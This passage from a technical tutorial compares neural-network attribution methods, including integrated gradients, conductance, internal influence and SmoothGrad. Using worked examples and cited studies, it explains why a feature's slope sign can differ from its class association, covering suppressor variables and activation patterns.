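$$\mathrm{IG}_k=(h_k-h'_k)\int_0^1\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_k}\big(h'+\alpha(h-h')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

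The integral is the average slope, and the factor in front of it is the feature's total change. The contributions satisfy completeness, which means that they add up to the difference between the logit at the actual activations and the logit at the baseline:

$$\sum_k \mathrm{IG}_k=z(h)-z(h').$$

This follows from the chain rule. At each point on the line, each feature contributes its slope times its rate of change, $h_k-h'_k$, to the logit's rate of change. Integrating the sum of these contributions along the line gives the total change in the logit.

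Along the line from a baseline of zero to input A, the activations are $(2\alpha,\alpha,\alpha)$. The first hidden unit receives $3\alpha-2$ and is active in the last third of the line. The second receives $2\alpha-1$ and is active in the last half. The average slope of feature 1 is therefore $2\times\frac13=0.667$, and multiplying this by the feature's activation of 2 gives 1.333. Feature 3 has an average slope of $-1.5\times\frac12=-0.75$.

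Feature 2 feeds both hidden units. Between $\alpha=\frac12$ and $\alpha=\frac23$, only the second unit is active, and the slope is −1.5. Between $\alpha=\frac23$ and $\alpha=1$, both are active, and the slope is 0.5. The average slope over the whole path is $\frac16\times(-1.5)+\frac13\times0.5=-0.083$.

| Input A, zero baseline | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local logit slope | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | |
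| Gradient times activation | 4 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Average slope along the line | 0.667 | −0.083 | −0.75 | |
| Integrated gradients | 1.333 | −0.083 | −0.75 | 0.5 |

Feature 2 has a positive slope and a negative contribution, and both are correct. The slope is positive because slightly more of the feature would raise the logit now. The contribution is the feature's share of the logit's rise from 0 to 0.5 when all three features grow together from zero. It is negative because feature 2 lowered the logit early on that path by more than it later raised it. In this report, only the slope determines whether a feature is promoting or suppressing, but integrated gradients is better for explaining how the network arrived at its current score.

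The method doesn't help with feature 1 on input B. The line from zero to B stops before the first hidden unit switches on, so the contribution, like the slope, is zero. To find an effect that has not started yet, the path has to continue to higher values of feature 1. If feature 1 rises from 0.5 to 2 while the other features stay fixed, its average slope is 1.333.

In code, one can treat the points on the line as a batch. Here `h` is the pooled vector of one input and `h0` is the baseline, both computed without recording gradients:

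```
alphas = (torch.arange(steps) + 0.5) / steps       # middle of each step
path = h0 + alphas[:, None] * (h - h0)             # one row per point
path.requires_grad_(True)
z = model.head(path)                               # one logit per point
slopes = torch.autograd.grad(z.sum(), path)[0]
contributions = (h - h0) * slopes.mean(0)
```

Completeness can be used to check whether there are enough steps. With ten steps, the contributions for input A are 1.2, −0.15 and −0.75, which sum to 0.3 instead of 0.5. With a hundred steps, the sum is 0.48.

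### Internal influence

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, average the slope too, but do not multiply it by the change in activation. They split the network into a lower part $h$, which computes the activations of a layer, and an upper part $g$, which computes the score from them. The internal influence of unit $k$ is

$$\chi_k=\int\frac{\partial g}{\partial h_k}\bigg|_{h(x)}P(x)\,dx,$$

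the average slope over inputs drawn from a distribution $P$ that the user chooses. If $P$ contains a single input, the result is the local slope. If it contains all the inputs of a class, the result is the mean slope discussed in the previous section. And if $P$ is spread evenly along a line from a baseline, it is an average slope like the one in the table.

Leino and colleagues derive the formula from three axioms. In a linear model, a variable's influence should be its coefficient. Two models with the same slopes wherever $P$ puts any weight should give the same influences. Mixing two distributions should mix the influences in the same proportion. Only the average slope satisfies all three, and two further axioms extend the result to hidden layers.

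They also tested whether units with large signed averages matter to a class. Of the 4,096 units in the first fully connected layer of VGG16, an image network, they kept only those with the most positive and most negative influence on one class and set the rest to zero. They then used the reduced network to decide whether a picture belonged to that class. The share of chainsaw pictures recognised rose from 0.14 to 0.71, and of pelican pictures from 0.65 to 0.95. Choosing units by their average activation gave 0.21 and 0.79. The researchers picked the numbers of units that worked best, which biases the comparison with the full network in favour of the reduced ones, but they also report the best result for selection by activation.

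Dhamdhere and colleagues object to internal influence because it does not satisfy completeness. In their example, a unit $y=-x$ passes its value straight to the output. When $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output goes from 0 to −1, but the internal influence of $y$ is +1, which they consider the wrong sign. Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures how sensitive the output is to a unit, while attribution measures how much of the output is due to it, and they see no reason to require completeness of influence. The example supports them. Increasing $y$ would raise the output, so its influence should be +1 even though its contribution was −1.

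### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed a measure of their own, conductance, which moves the network's original input along a straight line instead of moving the pooled activations. For a text classifier, the input $x$ consists of the word vectors, and the baseline $x'$ can be all zeros. The conductance of feature $k$ for a network output $F$ is

$$\mathrm{Cond}_k(x)=\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

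with both derivatives taken at $x'+\alpha(x-x')$. Each term of the sum is the part of input $i$'s contribution that passes through feature $k$, so one can also trace the feature's contribution back to single words or pixels. The conductances of all units in a layer add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, provided that the whole output depends on the input through that layer.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this total has a simpler form. The factor $x_i-x'_i$ is the rate at which input $i$ changes along the line. Multiplying it by $\partial h_k/\partial x_i$ and summing over all inputs gives, by the chain rule, the rate at which the feature's own activation changes:

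$$\mathrm{Cond}_k(x)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{dh_k}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

Conductance is therefore integrated gradients at the hidden layer, along whatever path the activations follow while the input moves in a straight line. Computing it means multiplying the slope at each step by the change in activation since the previous step, then adding up the products. This calculation needs no derivatives with respect to the input, which made the method practical for large models. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) computes conductance this way to choose between models that process both pictures and text.

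The path at the pooled layer is often curved. Suppose filter 1 has a bias of −2 and its best-matching phrase in input A gives a weighted sum of 4. As the word vectors grow from zero, the activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha-2)$, which stays at zero for the first half of the line and then rises to 2. If features 2 and 3 have no bias and grow steadily, the first hidden unit is active only for the last fifth of the line. The conductances are then 1.6, −0.35 and −0.75, which again sum to 0.5. If none of the filters had a bias, the pooled activations would grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and conductance would equal integrated gradients at the pooled layer.

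*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that an activation can also rise and then fall along the path. In the published version of their paper, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019) argue that the curved path is the right one because a straight line at the hidden layer can contradict the contributions of the inputs. Their example has two hidden units, $y_1=x_1^2$ and $y_2=x_2$, and an output of $\sqrt{y_1}\,y_2$, which equals $x_1x_2$ for positive inputs. When both inputs go from 0 to 1, integrated gradients gives each input ½. Each hidden unit depends on only one input, so it should also get ½, as it does under conductance. A straight line at the hidden layer instead gives $y_1$ ⅓ and $y_2$ ⅔. (The paper gives ⅔ for $y_1$ because it omits a factor of ½, but the contradiction remains.) This is a reason to prefer conductance for connecting a feature's contribution to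 particular words.

### How well the measures predict the effect of removing a feature

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on two networks. The first was GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, and they studied the 5,484 filters in nine of its hidden layers. For each of 100 photographs, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, switched them off one at a time and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell. They then did the same with the filters that ranked highest by internal influence, by activation, and by gradient times activation.

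The second network followed Kim's design for text and classified the sentiment of reviews. It had 50 numbers per word, 256 max-pooled filters (64 for each window of three to six words) and a layer of ten neurons between the pooled activations and the output. Here the test used 100 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The average correlations between each measure and the effect of ablation were:

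| Measure | Image network | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The low correlations for activation are to be expected, since an activation alone doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score.

Gradient times activation does better than conductance on the ablation test, but Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the test favours it. The test switches off one filter and leaves all the others at their present values, which is close to measuring a slope with a large step. On input A, setting feature 2 to zero lowers the logit by 0.5, which is exactly the feature's gradient times activation, while integrated gradients gives −0.083. Ablation and gradient times activation also both compare the present activation with zero, whereas conductance compares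 it with the filter's activation on a blank input, which isn't zero if the bias is positive.

Shrikumar and colleagues removed this second difference by setting units to their values on a blank input. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they did this for the 10% of units in a layer that had changed most, then compared the effect on the score with the sum of the units' contributions. Conductance still did no better than the local gradient times the change in activation, with mean errors of 458 against 457 in the first convolutional layer and 256 against 255 in the second. DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference backward through the network, had errors of 422 and 146 in those layers and ran about 37 times faster than conductance with ten steps. However, it can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. Shrikumar and colleagues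 caution against generalising from the good result for the simple gradient, because saturation can make it fail in other cases.

Other tests by Dhamdhere and colleagues were more favourable to conductance. When they switched off the image network's filters in order of conductance, the prediction changed after an average of 3.7 filters, and only three of the 100 photographs needed more than ten. Switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five photographs.

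They also tested whether the measures pick out filters that characterise a class. For each of four sets of five classes, they used each measure to select filters from 30 photographs per class, then trained a linear classifier on those filters alone. With five filters, average accuracy on new photographs was 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient times activation, 49% for internal influence and 47% for activation. With 20 filters, conductance led gradient times activation by only 88% to 84%. Conductance also did best on a text task, added in the published version, that sorted questions by the type of answer they require. With five filters, accuracy on this task was 87% for conductance, 81% for internal influence and 73% for gradient times activation.

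#### Filters that keep one sign

The sentiment network provides the most useful evidence on whether a feature can have a fixed direction. Dhamdhere and colleagues plotted the sign of each filter's conductance for about 4,000 sentences, treating values within 0.01 of zero as neutral. Very few of the 256 filters had both positive and negative values, and most contributed only to positive sentiment or only to negative sentiment.

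The two groups usually had opposing effects within the same sentence. In most of the 100 sentences in the ablation test, the effects of removing different filters had mixed signs and largely cancelled when summed. Some filters also had recognisable roles. Three contributed strongly to "not good", and a different set responded to "not bad". The researchers searched for other sentences with high conductance for the "not bad" filters and found mostly negated phrases such as "never boring".

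The plot shows contributions along a path, so it does not prove that the local slopes also keep one sign. But the correlation of 0.99 for gradient times activation suggests that the layers above the pooled activations were nearly linear for these sentences, and in a linear network each slope keeps the same sign everywhere.

#### Why did internal influence correlate negatively?

A correlation of −0.43 seems to suggest that average slopes tend to have the wrong sign in a text classifier. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute it to the change in the input, $x_i-x'_i$, and the derivative $\partial h_k/\partial x_i$, which both appear in the formula for conductance but not in the one for internal influence. With a zero baseline, the change in the input is the word vector itself. They report that the vector's values are mostly negative, which they think explains the negative correlation.

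The simpler form of conductance shows that this explanation is incomplete. The two factors matter only through their product summed over all inputs, which is the rate at which the activation changes. A negative number in a word vector multiplied by a negative filter weight raises the activation, just as two positive numbers would. If a feature's activation grows steadily from zero, its conductance equals its internal influence times its activation. A ReLU feature's activation cannot be negative, so conductance and internal influence have the same sign however many negative numbers the word vectors contain. For the same reason, a local slope never has the opposite sign to gradient times activation, the measure with a correlation of 0.99.

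The slopes and effects can still be negatively correlated, because correlation depends on sizes as well as signs. Suppose three filters have slopes of 1, 2 and 3 and activations of 9, 2 and 1. In a linear network, removing them lowers the score by 9, 4 and 3. The slopes and effects are all positive, yet their correlation is −0.93. This can only happen if the average slope isn't zero. When it is zero, the covariance between slopes and effects equals the average of the squared slope times the activation, which is never negative.

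Another possibility is that the average slope along the path differs in sign from the slope at its end, as it does for feature 2 on input A. But conductance uses the same slopes along the path and had a correlation of 0.88, so this probably didn't affect many important filters. The paper doesn't report the slopes or activations, so readers can't tell what happened. The main text of the published version no longer includes the ablation correlations or the explanation. The result is a good reason not to measure contribution by a slope's size, but it is weak evidence that the slope's sign is wrong.

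### The choice of baseline and path

A feature's contribution depends on the baseline. If input B replaces zero as the baseline for input A, only feature 1 changes along the line, so it receives the whole logit difference of 2 and features 2 and 3 receive nothing. The contributions then explain why A's score differs from B's, rather than how A's score arose from a state without any features.

With a baseline other than zero, a feature that raises the score can have a negative contribution, even in a linear network. Suppose a feature has a slope of 2 on every input, a mean activation of 1 over the dataset and an activation of 0.4 on this input. Relative to the mean, it contributes 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2. The contribution is negative because this input has less of the feature than average. A reader who took the negative sign to mean that the feature lowers the score would be wrong.

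Common baselines for images and texts include a black picture, zero word vectors and examples from the training data. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the zero vector as its example of an input without features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a matching sentence when one exists, such as "The parent" for "The parents" in a test of verb forms, and zero when it doesn't. A matching sentence differs from the input only in the property of interest. Leino and colleagues warn that the points between a baseline and an input may be unlike anything in the data, and that networks behave unpredictably on such inputs.

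The route matters as well as the starting point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that every path between the same two ends gives the same total, but that the division among the features depends on the path. The worked network shows how large the effect can be. All of the following paths lead from zero to input A, and each row sums to 0.5:

| Path | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
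|---|---|---|---|
| All features grow together | 1.333 | −0.083 | −0.75 |
| Feature 1 starts late, as in the conductance example | 1.6 | −0.35 | −0.75 |
| Feature 1 first, then 2, then 3 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Feature 3 first, then 2, then 1 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |

Feature 2's contribution ranges from −1.5 to 2, although the network and both ends of the path stay the same. Its local slope doesn't depend on any of these choices.

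#### Shortcuts along a curved path

Recent work on language models often approximates conductance. Arora and colleagues point out that one popular approximation averages the slopes along the path and then multiplies that average by the total change in activation. This is accurate if the activation changes at a constant rate. In the example where feature 1 starts late, its average slope is 0.4 and its total change is 2, so the approximation gives 0.8 instead of 1.6. The three contributions then sum to −0.3, although the logit rose by 0.5.

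In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined the slopes along a straight path for one connection inside GPT-2. The slopes were close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path, and the researchers used only five sample points. They proposed a path that follows the model's gradients to avoid flat regions, and reported that connections chosen this way reproduced the full model's behaviour up to 17.7% better than those chosen by earlier gradient methods.

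Features should receive no credit in a flat region, because the output does not change there, so the region itself does not make the integral wrong. But samples taken in flat regions leave fewer for the part of the path where the output does change. Taking more steps or spacing them differently would solve this without changing the path. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026), which measures the importance of neurons in a search model, describes a variant that takes most of its samples where the model's decision changes.

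Path methods don't always beat a single gradient. Arora and colleagues compared several measures on Llama 3.1, a language model, using a benchmark for identifying which of a model's connections account for its behaviour on a task. Lower scores are better, and a random choice scores 0.74. Averaged over five tasks, the local gradient times the change in activation scored 0.08, while two path methods scored 0.10 and 0.16. RelP, which also scored 0.08, treats the network's nonlinear operations as fixed multipliers for each input, so it needs only one backward pass. On the test of verb forms, RelP did better in almost all settings than integrated gradients, which used ten backward passes.

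### Noisy slopes

In deep networks, slopes can also fluctuate between inputs that look identical. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved a photograph's pixel values a tiny distance in a random direction, too little for anyone to see. The network classified every picture along the way correctly, but the derivatives with respect to the colours of one pixel changed considerably. Every ReLU that switches on or off changes the slope abruptly, and training does not specifically encourage smooth slopes. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) similarly describes gradient times activation at hidden units as prone to noisy fluctuations.

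SmoothGrad averages the slopes over noisy copies of the input,

$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n M(x+\varepsilon_i),$$

where $M$ is the ordinary gradient and each $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise from a normal distribution. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues found that a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They compared the resulting heatmaps by eye on 200 photographs, because nobody knew what the correct heatmap was. They present the idea that sharp fluctuations cause the noise as a conjecture and allow that the method may work for another reason.

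The same averaging works at the pooled layer. With pooled activations of (1.05, 1, 1), the first hidden unit of the worked network is barely active, and feature 2 has a logit slope of 0.5. If feature 1 were 0.95 instead, the slope would be −1.5. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.2 added to each activation, the first hidden unit is active about 57% of the time, so the average slope of feature 2 is 2 × 0.57 − 1.5, or about −0.36. The local slope is correct for a very small increase in feature 2, but calling the feature "promoting" would depend on a difference in feature 1 that may mean nothing.

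Adding noise directly to the features would give half of the absent ones negative activations, which a ReLU never produces. One can set negative values back to zero or add the noise to the word vectors or pixels instead. Because features differ in scale, it also makes sense to set the noise in proportion to each feature's standard deviation over the dataset.

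## Why a promoting feature need not be more common in the class

A feature can raise the probability of a class without being more common in inputs of that class. The slope describes how the network uses the feature while the others stay fixed, and computing it requires no labels. Comparing the feature's pooled activations across labelled inputs shows how common it is in each class, without any derivative. The two measurements often agree because training rewards a network for using features that tend to occur with the class, but they can disagree when features are correlated with each other.

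### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose that one filter in a review classifier responds to praise and also to exclamation marks, while another responds to exclamation marks alone. Let $s$ be 1 in positive reviews and 0 in negative ones, and let $d$ measure the exclamation marks, with values of 0, 1 and 2 that are equally common in both classes. The pooled activations are $h_1=s+d$ and $h_2=d$, which gives six equally frequent combinations:

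| $(h_1,h_2)$ | $d=0$ | $d=1$ | $d=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Negative reviews | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |

For feature 1, the values 1 and 2 are each as common in one class as in the other, so a classifier that uses only this feature gets at most four of the six combinations right. The difference $h_1-h_2$ equals $s$, so a classifier that uses this difference as its score gets all six right. The slope of this score with respect to feature 2 is −1, even though feature 2 has the same distribution in positive and negative reviews.

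Statisticians call feature 2 a suppressor variable, meaning that it is unrelated to the class but helps the model by cancelling noise in another variable. The term is easily confused with "suppressing feature", which refers only to the sign of the slope. A suppressor variable can promote the class. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a study of brain connections, gives an example in which one measurement is the target minus some noise and another is the noise itself. The best prediction is their sum, so the noise has a weight of +1.

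Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues analysed this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). Researchers in that field often train a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart, then read its weights as a map of the brain regions involved. In one of the paper's examples, channel 1 averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages zero in both. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, with variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. If the classes are equally common, a classifier using channel 1 alone would be correct in about 93% of cases, and one using both channels in about 99%.

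The weight can have the opposite sign from the difference between the class averages. If channel 2 averaged 0.4 less in the positive class than in the negative class, a gap of about one standard deviation of its noise, its best weight would still be positive. Increasing channel 2 would then raise the probability of the positive class, even though channel 2 is less common in that class.

*A Sparse Representation-Based Algorithm for Pattern Localization in Brain Imaging Data Analysis* makes the inference that Haufe and colleagues warn against. It takes a positive weight to mean that a brain location is more active during the first task than during the second, and describes the link between signs and classes as a common assumption.

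### Weights and activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a classifier's weights, which they call an extraction filter, from an activation pattern. The weights specify how to combine the measurements to recover a signal. The pattern describes how strongly, and in which direction, the signal appears in each measurement. The weights have to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, and a single weight doesn't show which it is doing.

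For a linear model with outputs $\hat s=W^\top x$, they prove that the corresponding patterns are

$$A=\Sigma_x W\,\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the measurements and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ that of the outputs. With a single output, the entry for measurement $k$ is simply

$$a_k=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_k,\hat s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}.$$

In the review example, the variances of the two features are 0.917 and 0.667, and their covariance is 0.667. With weights of 1 and −1, the covariances with the output are 0.917 − 0.667 = 0.25 and 0.667 − 0.667 = 0. Dividing these by the output's variance, 0.25, gives the pattern (1, 0). Feature 2 has a weight of −1 but a pattern entry of zero, which is correct because the feature is unrelated to the class.

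If the features are uncorrelated, each pattern entry is the weight times a positive number, so the entry and the weight have the same sign. Haufe and colleagues say this condition hardly ever holds for brain recordings. It is unlikely to hold exactly for pooled activations either, because different filters often respond to the same words.

The formula assumes a linear model. For a classifier with hidden layers, one can compare the average activations in the two classes directly. If the labels $y$ are 1 and 0, and a share $\pi$ of inputs has the label 1, then

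$$\mathrm{Cov}(h_k,y)=\pi(1-\pi)\,(\bar h_{k,1}-\bar h_{k,0}),$$

so the covariance with the label has the same sign as the difference in averages. Computing both quantities takes two lines:

```
use = slopes.mean(0)                            # how the network uses each feature
gap = h[y == 1].mean(0) - h[y == 0].mean(0)     # how much higher it is in the class
```

The pair supports different claims depending on the signs:

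| Slope | Average activation in the class | What one may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Higher | The network counts the feature towards the class, and the feature is more common or stronger there |
| Positive | About the same | The network counts the feature towards the class, but the average gives no reason to treat its presence as a sign of the class |
| Positive | Lower | The feature promotes the class although it is less common or weaker there; correlated features probably explain the difference |
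| Near zero | Higher | The feature goes with the class, but a small change in it barely affects the prediction |

The sign of an activation pattern also needs careful interpretation. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the transformation but interprets only the absolute size of the result, on the grounds that the coding of the labels, the penalties used in training and correlations between sources can all affect the sign.

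### Attribution methods on data with known suppressors

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanation methods can distinguish suppressors from features related to the class. They generated images of 8 by 8 pixels with a class signal in the upper and lower left corners and a distractor, unrelated to the class, in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore held no information about the class by itself, but it could help a classifier remove the distractor from the upper left. They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets of 1,000 images each, with signals of varying strength.

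The gradient of a linear classifier is its weights, and it marked the upper right corner as important. So did LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using game theory. Some methods ranked this corner above the lower left one, where the signal appeared without the distractor.

To score a method, Wilming and colleagues measured how often it ranked a pixel with class information above a pixel without any. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. LIME and two methods that shuffle one feature at a time levelled off at about 0.6, even when the classifier was almost perfect. Activation patterns and methods built on them came close to 1 when the signal was strongest.

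These scores use absolute values, so they do not measure how often a sign is misleading. The definition of a correct answer also favours activation patterns, which measure a feature's relation to the class rather than its use by the model. And the data were designed to contain strong suppressors. Wilming and colleagues say the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields.

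*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) reached a similar result by deriving the methods' outputs mathematically. Several methods give a suppressor non-zero importance when features are correlated. Keeping only the highest-ranked features typically doesn't solve this, since a suppressor can be among them.

### What the slope gets right

The slope is still correct. In the review example, raising feature 2 without changing feature 1 does lower the score by 1 per unit. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence a model can be useful, for example in debugging. But it is a mistake to treat a feature's influence on the model as a direct relation between the feature and the class.

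The slope can still reflect a conditional relation in the data. Among reviews with $h_1=1$, those with $h_2=0$ are positive and those with $h_2=1$ are negative. So feature 2 is unrelated to the class overall but strongly related to it once feature 1 is known. When a classifier predicts well, a steady negative slope is a reason to look for such a relation.

Wilming and colleagues illustrate the risk with a medical test. Suppose a marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A good model uses sex to correct for this difference. A doctor who sees that sex affects the prediction could wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease or, already knowing that it doesn't, wrongly distrust the model.

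The same confusion affects advice about which features to change. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that explanations of the form "the prediction would differ if this feature were different" may include suppressors. Changing a suppressor can change the prediction, but it does not affect the actual outcome.

### Tuning and gradients in an image network

The disagreement also appears in a network trained on ordinary photographs. In *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system model*, Lindsay and Miller (2018) compared what the feature maps of VGG16 respond to with how they affect its predictions. They used 20 categories, such as padlock, bakery and bathtub, with 35 photographs of each.

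Their measure of a map's preference for a category is its tuning value,

$$f_{k,c}=\frac{\bar r_{k,c}-\bar r_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\bar r_{k,c}$ is the map's average activity on photographs of category $c$, and $\bar r_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of its activity over all 700 photographs. A tuning value of 1 means that the map is one standard deviation more active than usual when the network sees that category.

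To get the gradient values, they transparently overlaid pairs of photographs, with one photograph in each pair showing the category of interest. They then computed the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each unit, always using that category as the correct answer, so reversing the sign gave the slope of $\log p_c$. They averaged these slopes over all positions in a map and over all images to get one signed number per map and category.

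Lindsay and Miller calculated the correlation between the two measures over the 20 categories for each map. The average correlation was above chance, but rose only from about 0.2 in the first of the 13 convolutional layers to about 0.5 in the last. Even in the last four layers, some maps that responded strongly to a category (a tuning value above 1) had a negative gradient value for it, so making them more active would have made the network less likely to choose that category. Part of the disagreement may come from the images, because Lindsay and Miller measured tuning on single photographs and gradients on overlays.

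They also tested which measure works better for changing the network's activity. The network had to detect whether a category was present in an overlay of two photographs or in a grid of four. Before any changes to its activity, it was right 64.4% of the time on overlays and 55.6% on grids, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then made each map in one layer more or less active in proportion to its tuning value. Doing this in the last convolutional layer raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on overlays and 22.8 on grids.

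Gradient values, recalculated for the detection task, gave the same peak improvement in the final layers as tuning values did. They did significantly better than tuning values in layers 5 to 8 on overlays and 5 to 9 on grids. Lindsay and Miller explain that strengthening the maps that prefer a category in one layer does not necessarily strengthen those that prefer it in the next. The gradient accounts for all the layers between a map and the output, so it has a clear advantage when there are many of them. With few layers left, preference was an equally good guide to improving detection, although it still gave the wrong sign for some maps.

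A map's gradient value also depends on the task. In another experiment, the network received striped patterns and had to either detect a given orientation or classify the colour of the stripes with that orientation. The maps' tuning to orientation was the same in both tasks, but their gradient values for the two tasks were not positively correlated.

Preference and direction sometimes match in an obvious way. In *Deep Transfer Learning for Multiple Class Novelty Detection*, Perera and Patel (2019) examined an image network with average pooling and a single output layer. They call a filter positive for a class if its weight for that class is positive. For the class "sand snake", the filters with the largest positive weights responded to snake-like shapes, while those with the most negative weights responded to unrelated patterns. However, the match was judged by eye for only one class, using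 the strongest filters, where one would expect the best match.

### Comparing inputs with and without the feature

Some researchers use the class comparison to decide a filter's direction. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil cis-acting combinatorial mRNA motifs by interpreting deep neural network*, studied networks that predict properties of messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. The networks learned to detect motifs, which are short patterns in the RNA sequence. The researchers wanted to know whether each motif raises or lowers the molecule's stability or the rate at which the cell translates it into protein.

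For each filter, they divide the sequences into those that activate it and those that don't, then test whether the average outcome differs between the two groups. If the average is significantly higher in the first group, they conclude that the motif is enhancing. If not, they call it inhibitory, although the lack of a significant difference could also mean that it has no effect. Several motifs that lowered stability in this analysis had also done so in earlier research.

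In the review example, this method would show no effect of feature 2, because half of the reviews that activate it are positive and so are half of those that don't. This result describes the reviews correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude that the classifier ignores feature 2.

A difference between the groups doesn't prove that the motif caused it, since sequences with the motif may also differ in other ways. This is a greater concern for the 13,000 natural sequences in one of Zeng and colleagues' two datasets than for the 280,000 randomly generated sequences in the other. In the random sequences, a motif's presence is largely independent of the rest of the sequence, so a difference in averages is much better evidence that the motif itself matters.

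### Filters that respond to the same phrase

Suppose two filters both respond to "did n't work" and their activations, features $h_1$ and $h_2$, are always equal. Then $3h_1-h_2$ and $h_1+h_2$ are two ways to write the same logit for the negative class, since both equal twice the shared activation on every review. Feature 2 suppresses the class in the first version but promotes it in the second, and we can't tell from any review which version is better.

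Factors unrelated to the data determine which version training produces. Plain gradient descent changes the two output weights by the same amount at every step, so their difference keeps its random starting value. A penalty on squared weights would favour the second version, because $1^2+1^2$ is less than $3^2+1^2$. Real filters rarely match exactly, but the closer they are, the less the data determine how the network divides the effect between them.

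The derivative depends on how the network behaves when one filter changes without the other, and training has provided no examples of that, even though the step is so small that the altered input barely differs from a real one. In discussing suppressors, Wilming and colleagues make the related point that correlated features cannot vary independently in real data, which limits how a single feature can influence the output.

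One can claim that the two matching filters together promote the negative class. Raising both by one unit raises the logit by 2 in either version, because their slopes have the same sum. It therefore makes sense to check the correlations between pooled activations before interpreting the sign of any single slope, and to report a joint slope for features that nearly always move together.

More generally, one can ask how the logit would change if feature $k$ rose and every other feature changed by the amount that usually accompanies such a rise. In a linear model, this slope is

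$$\sum_j\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h_j,h_k)}{\mathrm{Var}(h_k)}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h_k,z)}{\mathrm{Var}(h_k)},$$

which always has the same sign as the activation pattern. For the exclamation marks in the earlier example, a rise of 1 in feature 2 usually comes with a rise of 1 in feature 1, so the logit changes by 1 − 1 = 0. This is also what would happen if someone added exclamation marks to a review, since both filters respond to them.

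The joint slope doesn't replace the ordinary one, since a feature that has no effect on the network's prediction can have a positive joint slope just because it tends to appear alongside praise.

### Gradients that point off the data

A network can behave arbitrarily in directions in which the training data never vary, and matching filters are an extreme case of this problem. In genomics, researchers know some of these directions exactly. A network that takes DNA as input usually receives four numbers for each position, one each for A, C, G and T. The number is 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the others, so the four always sum to 1. The training data never include an input in which all four rise together, but the gradient still includes the network's response to such a change.

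Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this part of the gradient by subtracting the average of the four slopes at each position:

$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{l,a}=G_{l,a}-\frac14\sum_{b}G_{l,b},$$

where $l$ is the position and $a$ the letter. Suppose that the slopes for A, C, G and T are 5, 4, 4 and 3. All four letters seem to raise the prediction, which makes little sense when more of one letter means less of another. After the correction the slopes are 1, 0, 0 and −1, so A promotes and T suppresses relative to the average letter. The differences between letters stay the same. Majdandzic and colleagues found that the correction was largest where the four values were all positive or all negative.

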